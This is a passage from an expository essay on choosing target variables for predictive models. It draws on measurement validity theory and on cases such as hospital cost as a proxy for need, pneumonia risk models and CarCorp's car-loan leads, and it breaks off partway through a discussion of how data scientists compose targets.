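Next, the researcher assumes that cost measures need and works out what the records should then show. Patients with several serious illnesses should cost more, and expensive patients should have more emergency admissions. Bills should not fall sharply in the month after patients lose their insurance. If they do, either cost is a poor measure of need or one of the laws is wrong. A single failure does not show which, but a researcher whose measure keeps failing such tests can no longer claim that it reflects the construct.

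Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the only aim is to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if someone calls it a test of proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students have more reason to sweat over an exam. Suppose that scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should have been related to class and career aims, so the near-zero correlations, which are as important here as the high ones, make that interpretation much less plausible.

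Correlations are only one kind of evidence for validity. Researchers can also compare groups that should differ, as Thurstone and Chave did when they showed that churchgoers and others scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. They can intervene and check whether scores change as expected, or study how people arrive at their scores. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are weaker evidence of poor mathematical ability. At a hospital, researchers could study how costs arise by following twenty patients from first symptom to final bill and noting where need and cost diverged.

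A very high correlation with a related variable can also count against a measure's validity. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an item in a children's intelligence test that correlated at 0.95 with age, because older children are not always more able. A target that matched a hospital's bills almost exactly would likewise be suspect as a measure of patients' need.

People can stop relying on the criterion they first used to develop a measure. They first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why. Today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A hospital could likewise start with cost as a rough guide to need and replace it as it learned more, provided that someone kept looking for a better measure.

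### A matrix that separates the construct from the method

Cronbach and Meehl explained what a validation should achieve but not how to lay one out. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim credits Campbell and Fiske with the next step, which they took in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They observed that every score reflects both the intended trait and the method of measuring it. For example, two questionnaires can correlate because some people tick "agree" to everything. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

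Suppose a hospital measures health need and access to care, each in two ways, from its records and from nurses' interviews with patients. The records provide two candidate measures of need, the number of chronic conditions and annual cost. The correlations below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Conditions | Cost | Access (records) | Need (interview) | Access (interview) |
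|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | (0.90) | | | | |
| Cost | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | |
| Access (records) | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Need (interview) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Access (interview) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that two measures of the same trait, taken by different methods, agree reasonably well. The number of conditions correlates at 0.60 with the nurses' scores for need, and cost correlates with them at 0.35. Both correlations are respectable, so a hospital that applied only this requirement might accept either measure.

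That agreement must also be higher than the measure's correlation with a different trait measured by a different method. The number of conditions passes easily, since its correlation with the nurses' scores for access is only 0.10. Cost fails because its correlation with those access scores is 0.50, which is higher than its correlation with their scores for illness.

Finally, the agreement must be higher than the measure's correlation with a different trait measured by the same method. The agreement for conditions, 0.60, is well above the correlation of 0.25 with access in the records, but the agreement for cost, 0.35, is well below the corresponding correlation of 0.60. Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used, but checking this takes at least three traits.

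Real measures often do badly on tests of validity. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske examined, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates seem mostly to have rated how much they liked each child. In a study of military officers' leadership that used ratings from the officers and their subordinates, only one of eleven qualities met even the easier of the two comparisons. Campbell and Fiske thought the evidence was worse than most psychologists would expect.

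They also proposed definitions of reliability and validity that are useful for judging a held-out score. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Predicting next year's bills from this year's compares a billing system with itself. The model's held-out score is therefore closer to a reliability than to a validity, and predicting the billing system's quirks will raise it as much as predicting the patients' illnesses will.

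### What makes a measure valid

Theorists who accepted all this still disagreed about what the word "valid" describes. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test measures an attribute adequately from the ethical question of whether using the test for some purpose is appropriate. He later treated both as part of validity. Messick (1988) argued in *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* that people act on what they take a score to mean, so a theory of validity has to cover the values and consequences involved. Messick (1990) defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. He applied this definition to any way of documenting consistent behaviour or attributes, which would include a hospital's cost records.

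Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, split the single judgement into a chain of claims. Anyone who proposes to use a score must set out each claim that leads from the observation to the decision, then test those that look weakest. For cost, the claims might be that the billing system records charges correctly, that one year's cost is typical of the patient, that a higher typical cost means greater need, and that patients with greater need should get the places. Each use of a score needs its own argument. If the hospital wants cost forecasts for its budget, it needs only the first two claims, and cost may be an excellent target.

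Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had become too complicated. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. Correlations are evidence about whether a test is valid, but validity does not consist of them. For the hospital, cost is a valid measure of sickness if getting sicker makes a patient's bills go up. It does for most insured patients, but it may not for someone who never sees a doctor.

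The accounts differ on an insurer that uses a perfect measure of need to drop its sickest customers. Borsboom and colleagues could say that the measure is valid and the insurer is behaving badly. On Messick's account, the judgement of validity also covers how the scores are used, so they are not valid for this purpose. Kane would look for the missing step in the insurer's argument, which is presumably that sick people ought to lose their cover.

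Kane's approach seems the most practical for choosing a target, because a team using it must state the intended use and has a list of claims to check. Borsboom and colleagues' definition is clearer, but it raises the difficult question of whether health need exists in the sense the definition requires. If "need" is only a convenient name for a person's combined illnesses, it may not cause anything beyond what the illnesses cause. Socioeconomic status raises the same problem, because a high income seems to be part of having high status rather than an effect of it.

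### Applying validity to a target variable

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer scientists by combining seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. They applied several of these to cost as a measure of need, and the table applies all seven.

| Kind of validity | What to check | Cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the values look plausible | Mostly plausible: very sick patients tend to have large bills |
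| Content | Whether it covers the construct and nothing else | Poor: bills depend on access to care as well as on health |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with measures already known to be sound | Needs a comparison that does not itself come from bills |
| Discriminant | Whether it tracks other constructs too closely | Poor: race is related to cost in ways that differences in health do not explain |
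| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that nobody used to build it | Poor across groups: equal predicted costs do not mean equal health |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what people already know about the construct | Mixed: it would make groups with worse health but less access look healthier |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it | Sick patients with poor access lose places |

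Face validity is mainly useful for rejecting a measure. Coston and colleagues compare it to a significance test, in which failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. Cost looks sensible at first, which is probably why so many developers used it.

The entries on race rest on work by Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied a model that predicted cost to select patients for a care programme. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, but that figure is weak evidence unless we know how many Black patients there were and how sick they were. Their finding that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the model underestimated how sick the Black patients were. Testing the model's cost predictions on held-out data could not have revealed this.

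Coston and colleagues turned validity theory into a sequence of questions that a team can discuss before building anything. The team describes the decision it wants to improve and imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future. For a child welfare hotline, whose staff decide which reports to investigate, the team might ask the oracle whether a reported child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then lists the outcomes recorded in its files and works out how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for which families.

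One candidate outcome is a second report to the hotline. The agency can observe this for every family, but people can report a family when nothing is wrong, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour. Another is the removal of the child from home, which the agency can observe only for reports that it investigates. Some evidence supports using removal as the target. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that a risk score built to predict removal also identified children who were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. Hospital records are a useful check because they do not depend in any obvious way on the hotline's decisions, although injuries are a poor measure of neglect.

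The questions also cover whether the decision changes the outcome. If an investigation leads to help for a family, the child may then be safe, and a model trained on the records will rate such families as low risk. The agency might then stop investigating the families who had benefited most from investigation. For the hospital, the oracle's question might be how sick a patient will be next year without a place in the programme. The cost records of patients who had places do not show this directly, because the programme may have changed their costs. Hospitals can also miss care that patients receive elsewhere, so the team would have to ask which patients this affects.

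Later questions are whether the features plausibly relate to the outcome, whether the training cases resemble the people the model will serve, and what benefits the team expects in return for any weaknesses. Coston and colleagues present this as a sketch of a protocol and say it is not enough on its own to justify using a model. Still, a team could answer most of the questions about cost in an afternoon with a doctor and someone from the billing department.

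### Objections to putting validity first

Many teams have neither the data nor the theory that validation requires. Jacobs and Wallach admit that validation can take a long time, and even psychologists, who invented it, often skip it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of laws, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. It may therefore seem unreasonable to expect a hospital's data team to validate its measures more thoroughly than psychologists do.

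But validating a target takes far fewer cases than training a model on it. Three hundred nurse interviews may be too few to train on, yet they would estimate a correlation of 0.35 between cost and the nurses' scores to within about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the 0.60 for chronic conditions. The theory behind the validation can also be crude. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychology's laws were vague and incomplete, and the three laws of need listed earlier are simple. A team that cannot write down even these has little basis for saying that its model predicts need. The nurses' scores have faults too, and people disagree about whether such checks amount to anything more than further correlations.

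Another complaint is that validation does not produce a single number. Cronbach and Meehl could offer only a range for how much of an imagined test's reliable variance reflects creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. The test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, so at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, they take 36 per cent (0.60²) as a tentative minimum for the share that does. That share is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent, a range too wide for a leaderboard to rank many targets.

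A range can still be enough to choose between two targets, and so can evidence with no number attached. In the hospital's matrix, the number of conditions does better than cost in every comparison that Campbell and Fiske require. The choice is harder when one target has better content but agrees less well with other measures. Validity theory has no rule for weighing one against the other, so a team that already has a favourite can stress whichever evidence suits it. Held-out performance has an advantage here. Writing down the checks before looking at the data would remove some of this freedom, but the team would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

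The most difficult objection to answer is that some constructs have no agreed content. Cronbach and Meehl recognised that validation can convince only people who accept roughly the same network of laws about the construct. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same results can persuade the second that a test is valid and the first that it is not. The problem is worse for "merit", which an admissions officer might use to mean a student's grades, how much the student achieved with few advantages, or what the student is likely to contribute later.

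Jacobs and Wallach reply that people need not agree on one meaning before they measure anything, as long as they state which meaning they are using. They criticise a proposed method for fair selection because it assumes that each candidate has a true quality that is easy to measure, which hides the disagreement about what quality is. A university that trains a model on first-year grades has already chosen one meaning of quality, even if it did not intend to. The reply is a good reason to state the meaning openly, but it also implies that validity tests cannot determine which meaning to choose. A university could develop one measure of academic preparation and another of obstacles overcome, and even if both passed every test in this section, it would still have to decide which to reward.

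## The case for judging a target by the decisions it leads to

On the consequences-first view, a target is right if acting on its predictions does more good than acting on predictions of something else. Validity and held-out performance matter only so far as they help with that. For example, a university that cannot agree on what "merit" means could compare what would happen to the students it admitted and the ones it rejected if it selected by academic preparation or by obstacles overcome.

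Valid measurement and accurate prediction often lead to better decisions, but they don't guarantee them. Hospital staff can record a target without error, a model can predict it accurately, and patients can still die because a doctor acted on the prediction. The standard example is a 1990s project on deaths from pneumonia.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A doctor who sees a patient with pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient or arrange treatment at home. Admission is expensive, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so a low-risk patient is better off at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression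 had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

Another model was less accurate than the network but consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. These patients died less often because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that followed the model would have sent them home without that treatment.

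The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they worried that it had learned others they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care. They used logistic regression instead, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on data about 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died, and it learned the asthma pattern too. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly for the same reason.

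The target had few faults by the two standards discussed so far. The asthma rule improved held-out performance because the held-out patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Death is also about as easy to record correctly as any outcome in medicine. The researchers wanted to predict deaths, and they trained their models on deaths rather than on a convenient stand-in such as cost.

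The trouble was that the records showed deaths under the care each patient actually received, while the doctors needed to know who would die if sent home. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. Let D be 1 if a hospital admits a patient and 0 if it sends the patient home. Each patient then has two potential outcomes, Y₀ (death or survival at home) and Y₁ (death or survival in hospital), and the file contains only the one that happened:

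Y = D·Y₁ + (1 − D)·Y₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals admit every asthmatic and a random half of the other patients.

| | Would die if sent home (Y₀) | Would die if admitted (Y₁) | Share admitted | Deaths in the records (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 30% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| No asthma | 12% | 10% | 50% | 11% |

A model that predicts 5 per cent for asthmatics and 11 per cent for the others is exactly right about Y. But a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and for every hundred it sent home, 25 more would die than if they had stayed. Sending home a hundred of the other patients instead would lead to two more deaths.

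Nobody could learn the 30 per cent figure from these records, because they include no asthmatics who went home. Both changing the weight by hand and explaining the pattern therefore rely on medical judgement. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought asthmatics had "probably" gone straight to hospital or intensive care, and also that they notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner. If they arrive earlier in the illness, some of their advantage might remain even at home. The doctors could be fairly sure the model was dangerous without knowing the correct risk.

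### Target specification bias

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that developers in medicine often judge models against the wrong target. They usually count a model as accurate to the extent that it reproduces the labels in a good dataset, but decision-makers usually want to know the outcome under a specified course of action. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. It arises because a patient's features affect the outcome both directly and through the care that staff choose for such a patient, while a doctor who is choosing the care wants to know only the direct effect.

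Tal distinguishes this from the familiar problem with proxies. Cost and illness are different kinds of thing, and a hospital that trains on cost might find a better label. No better label exists for deaths under equal care, even though they are the same kind of thing as recorded deaths, because nobody can record a death that would have happened under different care. More data from the same hospital would not expose the problem, since its staff would go on sending asthmatics to intensive care. The bias can also arise without anyone doing anything wrong, and in the pneumonia case it arose because the doctors were doing their jobs well.

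Tal suggests that developers follow the example of people who build atomic clocks. Clock builders define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory contains. They therefore estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal, for instance by varying the density of the atoms and calculating what the frequency would be at zero density. They then count the remaining uncertainty against the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way, relative to the counterfactual outcome and with a margin for what they do not know. The comparison is useful but a little optimistic, because physicists have an excellent theory of the caesium atom and can vary the density whenever they like, whereas a hospital cannot withhold care from asthmatics to find out how many would die.

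A comparison under "equal care" also needs to specify which care everyone receives, because the ranking of patients can depend on it. In the invented table, asthmatics are safer than other patients if everyone goes to hospital but in much greater danger if everyone stays at home. Tal accepts that a doctor may need a separate prediction for each treatment, and that choosing the relevant one requires knowledge of the particular decision.

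Acting on a prediction can also change whether it comes true. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* contrasts pneumonia, where a prediction of low risk can defeat itself, with unemployment, where a prediction of high risk can fulfil itself. Suppose an employment office gives less help to people whom its model expects to stay out of work, and they then stay out of work because of it. The model will look accurate, but its good performance after deployment is partly a result of the harm. People who judge targets by their consequences therefore have a strong reason not to rely on that performance.

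### Five ways a proxy can depart from the outcome that matters

Most real targets combine this problem with ordinary measurement error. Guerdan and colleagues drew a causal diagram that separates the two problems. It contains the decision D, the recorded features X, and any facts Z available to the decision-makers but not to the model. The construct's potential outcomes, Y*₀ and Y*₁, are what would actually happen under each decision, and the proxy's potential outcomes, Y₀ and Y₁, are what would be recorded.

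| Problem | What happens | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the construct, even under the same decision | Y₀ ≠ Y*₀ or Y₁ ≠ Y*₁ for some cases | A patient has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses |
| Intervention effects | The past decision changed the outcome | Y*₁ ≠ Y*₀ for some cases | A student passes because of tutoring, so the file makes her look safe without it |
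| Selective labels | The file shows the outcome under only one decision | Y₁ is missing when D = 0 | A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on the features, so some groups are over- or under-represented | P(X given D = 1) ≠ P(X) | A bank's repayment records come mostly from people with steady jobs |
| Confounding | An unrecorded fact affected both the decision and the outcome | Z influences D and Y* | Doctors admit patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty |

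When the decision has no effect on the outcome, measurement error is the only one of these complications that can arise. If a model helps moderators judge whether an online comment is toxic, for example, removing the comment does not change how toxic it was. When the decision does affect the outcome, a team has to specify which potential outcome it wants to predict. An agency that offers help, such as tutoring, usually wants to know who would do badly without it, which is Y*₀. A bank or a bail court needs to know what would happen if it granted the loan or release, which is Y*₁. Researchers seldom study these complications. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with a model's help treated the proxy as the construct and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes.

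The problems can also make each other worse. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who is left out of a care programme and has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses (Y*₀ = 1, Y₀ = 0). In the programme, she would have avoided the heart attack but been mistakenly diagnosed with one (Y*₁ = 0, Y₁ = 1). The programme would have prevented her heart attack, but anyone comparing the two possible records would conclude that it caused one.

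The paper finds a milder version of this in data from the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Among patients outside the programme, using high cost as a proxy for high need wrongly labelled 37 per cent of those without high need as needy and missed 39 per cent of those with high need. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent. Closer supervision probably leads to more appointments and tests, and so to higher costs for the same degree of illness.

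If a is the rate of false alarms and b the rate of misses, the share of a group with high need follows from the share with high cost:

P(Y* = 1) = (P(Y = 1) − a) / (1 − a − b)

If 70 per cent of a group of enrolled patients have high costs, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.23, so about 26 per cent have high need. If only 50 per cent of a group outside the programme have high costs, it gives (0.50 − 0.37) / 0.24, so about 54 per cent have high need, which is about twice the share in the enrolled group despite the lower costs.

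This correction requires knowing the error rates, and it assumes that they are the same for all patients who receive the same decision. Obermeyer and colleagues' finding about race is a reason to doubt that assumption when the target is cost. Estimating what would have happened under the other decision also requires that each kind of patient had some chance of receiving either decision. This condition is not met if hospitals admit every patient with asthma.

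Guerdan and colleagues tested their correction on simulated data, where they knew every potential outcome. In one test, the proxy missed 30 per cent of bad outcomes and wrongly recorded 10 per cent of good ones as bad. A model that corrected for neither these errors nor the effects of past decisions correctly predicted the outcome without intervention 53 per cent of the time. Perfect labels alone raised this to 61 per cent, and allowing for past decisions alone raised it to 68 per cent. Correcting for both gave 73 per cent, but only when the researchers supplied the true error rates. When the method had to estimate them, accuracy was 66 per cent, lower than when allowing for past decisions alone. A team that plans to correct its target would therefore benefit from measuring the error rates first, perhaps by checking a few hundred cases by hand.

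### When the outcome does not tell you what to do

Even a perfect forecast of Y*₀ may be a poor guide to action. For example, a student may be almost certain to leave college because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not keep her. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) quote an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." Their paper, *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, studies when predicting an outcome helps someone to improve it.

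Their model has four parts. Each person has some hidden *states*, such as being short of money or not having learned enough calculus. The states determine the *outcome*, for example whether the student returns for a second year. A planner can take *measurements* that give information about the states, and can then take an *action* that changes one of them at a cost c, where a good outcome is worth 1. The *prediction value* of a measurement is how well the planner can predict the outcome from it. Its *action value* is how much the planner gains by choosing the best action for each possible result of the measurement:

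V(M) = E[u(Y after the action)] − E[u(Y)] − E[cost of the action]

where u is the value of an outcome to the planner.

Suppose a student returns if and only if she has enough money and knows enough calculus. A quarter of students lack the money and a quarter lack the calculus, independently. Of 160 students, 90 will return, 30 lack only money, 30 lack only calculus, and 10 lack both. The college can give each student financial aid or tutoring, but not both, and it can find out only one thing about each student.

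| What the college finds out | Accuracy in predicting who leaves | Net gain if help costs 0.5 | Net gain if help costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | 100% | 0 | 16 |
| Who is short of money | 81% | 10 | 28 |
| Who lacks calculus but has enough money | 75% | 15 | 28 |

Even if the college knows which 70 students will leave, it does not know what any of them needs. At the higher price, tutoring all 70 would cost 35 and keep only 30, so the college does better to do nothing. If it knows who is short of money, it can give aid to those 40 students and keep 30 of them at a cost of 20. If it knows who lacks only calculus, it can tutor those 30 students and keep them all at a cost of 15. At this price, the ranking by usefulness is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

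Liu and colleagues then prove a general result for outcomes and states that are either good or bad. They call an action *sufficient* if it produces the good outcome whatever a person's states. If a sufficient action exists, no measurement has a higher action value than the outcome itself. If none exists, then at any cost below 1 some other measurement has a higher action value.

The proof is short. Suppose a planner knows only that a person's outcome will be bad (Y = 0), and let a be the best action in that case. The planner takes it for everyone with a bad outcome, though it works only for some, so

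V(Y) = max(0, P(Y = 0 and a works) − c·P(Y = 0))

Now consider a measurement M that picks out only the people for whom a would work. Acting on M achieves the same successes and wastes nothing on the others:

V(M) ≥ (1 − c)·P(Y = 0 and a works)

This is larger whenever the action would fail to help at least one person. A further theorem covers planners who can take several measurements. If the forecast still affects what the planner does, and the resulting action would fail for some of the people in question, replacing the forecast with another measurement gives a better set of measurements.

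The theorem has limited practical reach. Its better measurement is, in effect, knowing both that a student will leave and that tutoring would stop her, which few colleges could find out. It also assumes that the planner already knows how the states produce the outcome. In practice, it still supports a preference for measuring causes that someone can act on. Midterm grades may be a better predictor of who leaves than a diagnostic calculus test, but the college can use the test to decide whom to tutor. Doctors treat Lyme disease based on its bull's-eye rash for a similar reason. Many patients never get the rash, so it is far from a perfect predictor of who is ill, but a patient who has it needs treatment for Lyme disease specifically. Liu and colleagues also mention a student-success programme at Georgia State University that predicts several separate risks, each with its own response, and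 has reported good results.

### Whether to predict at all

If predictions of outcomes often fail to guide action, perhaps institutions should stop basing some decisions on them. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) come close to this conclusion in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that people should presume any such system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

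"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems that had serious effects on people's lives, including systems for bail, child welfare, hiring and loans. The eight came from 47 examples found in a search of 387 articles, reports and web pages. The paper checks each system for seven flaws. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may differ from the construct, and the training cases may differ from the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people have no effective way to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to suit the model. The paper finds at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system.

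That tally is less damning than it looks, because some of the partial evidence comes from similar systems, and the eight were chosen for their importance and may not be typical. The argument is more persuasive about how the choice of target can narrow the options considered. A court that predicts who will miss a hearing is likely to think about whom to detain rather than how to help defendants attend. In another example, officials considered giving donated kidneys to the patients who would live longest afterwards. Patients whose kidneys failed young would then have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed, and predicting survival more accurately would not have solved the problem.

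Wang and colleagues also reject Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of "prediction policy problems". The standard example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain because the umbrella does not affect the weather and keeps anyone dry. Wang and colleagues report finding no real problem of this kind. That seems too strong. A doctor's decision to test for a heart attack does not change whether the patient is having one, so the case discussed earlier comes fairly close, though hospitals know who had a heart attack mainly among the patients they tested.

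The obvious reply is that somebody still has to decide who gets bail. Without a model, this is often a judge working from experience and intuition. The judge is also predicting the future, but nobody records what the judge is predicting or tests the predictions on held-out cases. Guerdan and colleagues note that a long line of research has found that statistical tools outperform experts in many prediction tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

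But they also suggest alternatives to unaided judgement: published rules, simple formulas that staff can work out by hand, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They cite Dressel and Farid, who found that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. These results weaken the case for buying COMPAS, but they do not show that judges do better.

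Accuracy on the recorded outcome also cannot settle the comparison between judges and models, because the judge may have been pursuing a goal that the record leaves out, in which case the test favours the model. A fairer test would randomly assign similar cases to different ways of deciding and compare what happened to the people. Until someone has done that for a particular decision, the reply is a good reason not to ban prediction outright but does not justify any particular target.

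### Whether consequences are part of validity

Psychologists had already argued about whether such harms bear on a measure's validity. Messick included the consequences of using a score in the judgement of its validity, but he counted a harm against a measure only if it came from a flaw in the measurement, such as contamination or deficiency. For example, if a hiring test rejects good mechanics because its questions are hard to read, the harm is evidence that the test partly measures reading. People who cannot repair engines may also be disappointed when the test rejects them, but their disappointment is not evidence of a flaw in the test.

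Gregory Cizek, an American specialist in educational testing, argued in *Defining and Distinguishing Validity* (2012) that validity concerns only whether scores mean what their users take them to mean. He treated whether anyone should use the scores as a separate question, which also involves costs, alternatives and side effects. He did not think the two kinds of evidence could be added together, since good results do not give a score a meaning it lacks, nor does strong evidence about its meaning make a cruel use acceptable.

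The pneumonia case fits either account once someone states the interpretation in full. If a doctor reads the model's output as "this patient's risk of dying if sent home", that reading is false for asthmatics, so Cizek could call it invalid without mentioning the deaths it might cause. But in Liu and colleagues' college example, a perfect forecast of who will leave means exactly what the college thinks it means, and its only fault is that it does not help the college choose between aid and tutoring. Calling that forecast invalid would lead the college to look for a better measure of leaving, when it needs to measure something else.

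Cizek's division is therefore clearer for choosing a target, but it has a practical danger that Messick's avoids. A vendor can certify that a score is valid and leave the hospital to decide whether to use it, while the hospital takes the certificate as permission. If the two judgements are to be separate, someone has to be responsible for judging whether the score should be used.

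## The case for balancing validity and performance in practice

The person choosing a target variable is often a data scientist with a deadline and records collected for another purpose. No target in such records is perfect, so many practitioners weigh validity against performance, cost and other practical concerns. Whether this is good practice depends on how they weigh them.

### From good leads to credit scores

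Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a corporate team that tried two targets in one project and could not make either work. One of the researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. One of its subsidiaries, called CarCorp in the paper, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted better leads so that the dealers would keep buying them.

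The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they decided to judge leads by whether a particular dealer would finance the person. The obvious target was each dealer's past lending decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said they could not train a model on so few decisions and urged the company to collect more.

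Meanwhile, the team looked for a substitute. Credit scores matter a great deal to dealers, and CarCorp had scores for about a tenth of its leads, but only as ranges, such as 476–525, that varied by supplier. The business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan, so a model would only have to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500. But many people were in the range that straddled 500, and the best models were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help, and the company would have had to buy a commercial dataset to find out whether it would. Two months later, the company halted the project.

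By then the target was three steps removed from the original goal. A score above 500 stood for a dealer's approval, which stood for being financeable, which stood for being a good lead. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each step was reasonable, but the errors accumulate. If each variable correlated at 0.8 with the next, and the errors at different steps were unrelated, the target's correlation with lead quality would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

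The change of target also affected who would get a loan. A model of dealers' decisions could send a person with a credit score of 450 to the dealer most likely to lend, while a model of credit scores would exclude that person, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. But a model of dealers' decisions would repeat any prejudice in those decisions, and the credit-score model might introduce dealers to customers they would have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is clearly fairer. They report that the team never openly debated the question, and that the available data, the cost of more data and the needs of the business influenced the choice much more.

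They conclude that such translations are "always imperfect and partial", which supports the practitioners' view that no perfect target exists. The case is less encouraging about how practitioners balance validity and performance. The team gave up one target for lack of data and the other for lack of accuracy, and the link between a score of 500 and a good lead was based on older market analysis and some word of mouth.

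### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and Saxena interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one. The data scientists usually began with the data, tried a target, saw what was wrong with it and tried again, whereas in textbook measurement a researcher defines a construct and then collects data to measure it. The paper compares their approach to *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand.

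Some data scientists accepted a less valid target for the sake of simplicity or portability, or because resources were limited. A team that scored school essays by computer considered using several targets, which might have been more valid, but kept a single one because the more complex code was too unreliable to run across the country. A data scientist at an online mathematics tutor needed more test scores but did not want to take more lesson time from pupils. Another, who worked with veterinary records, used coarse health information so the model would work at different clinics. These are good reasons to compromise, since a more valid target is of little use if no school or clinic can run the model.

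When a target failed one of the data scientists' criteria, they had five ways to change it, which Guerdan and Saxena call piggybacking, composing, bridging, refining and swapping.

*Piggybacking* means borrowing a formulation that others have used. The essay team adopted the most common measure of accuracy in its field, but the model that scored best on it almost never gave the top mark of six. Some pupils would rewrite an essay thirty times or more, trying for a perfect score they had almost no chance of getting, so the team switched to a measure that left some chance of a six. The team had borrowed a measure of accuracy rather than a target, but a borrowed target can fail in the same way when the new setting differs from the old one.

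*Composing* means combining several outcomes into one target. One data scientist wanted to capture the "academic work ethic" of new college students, and used the difference between their school grades and the grades one would expect from their standardised test scores:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

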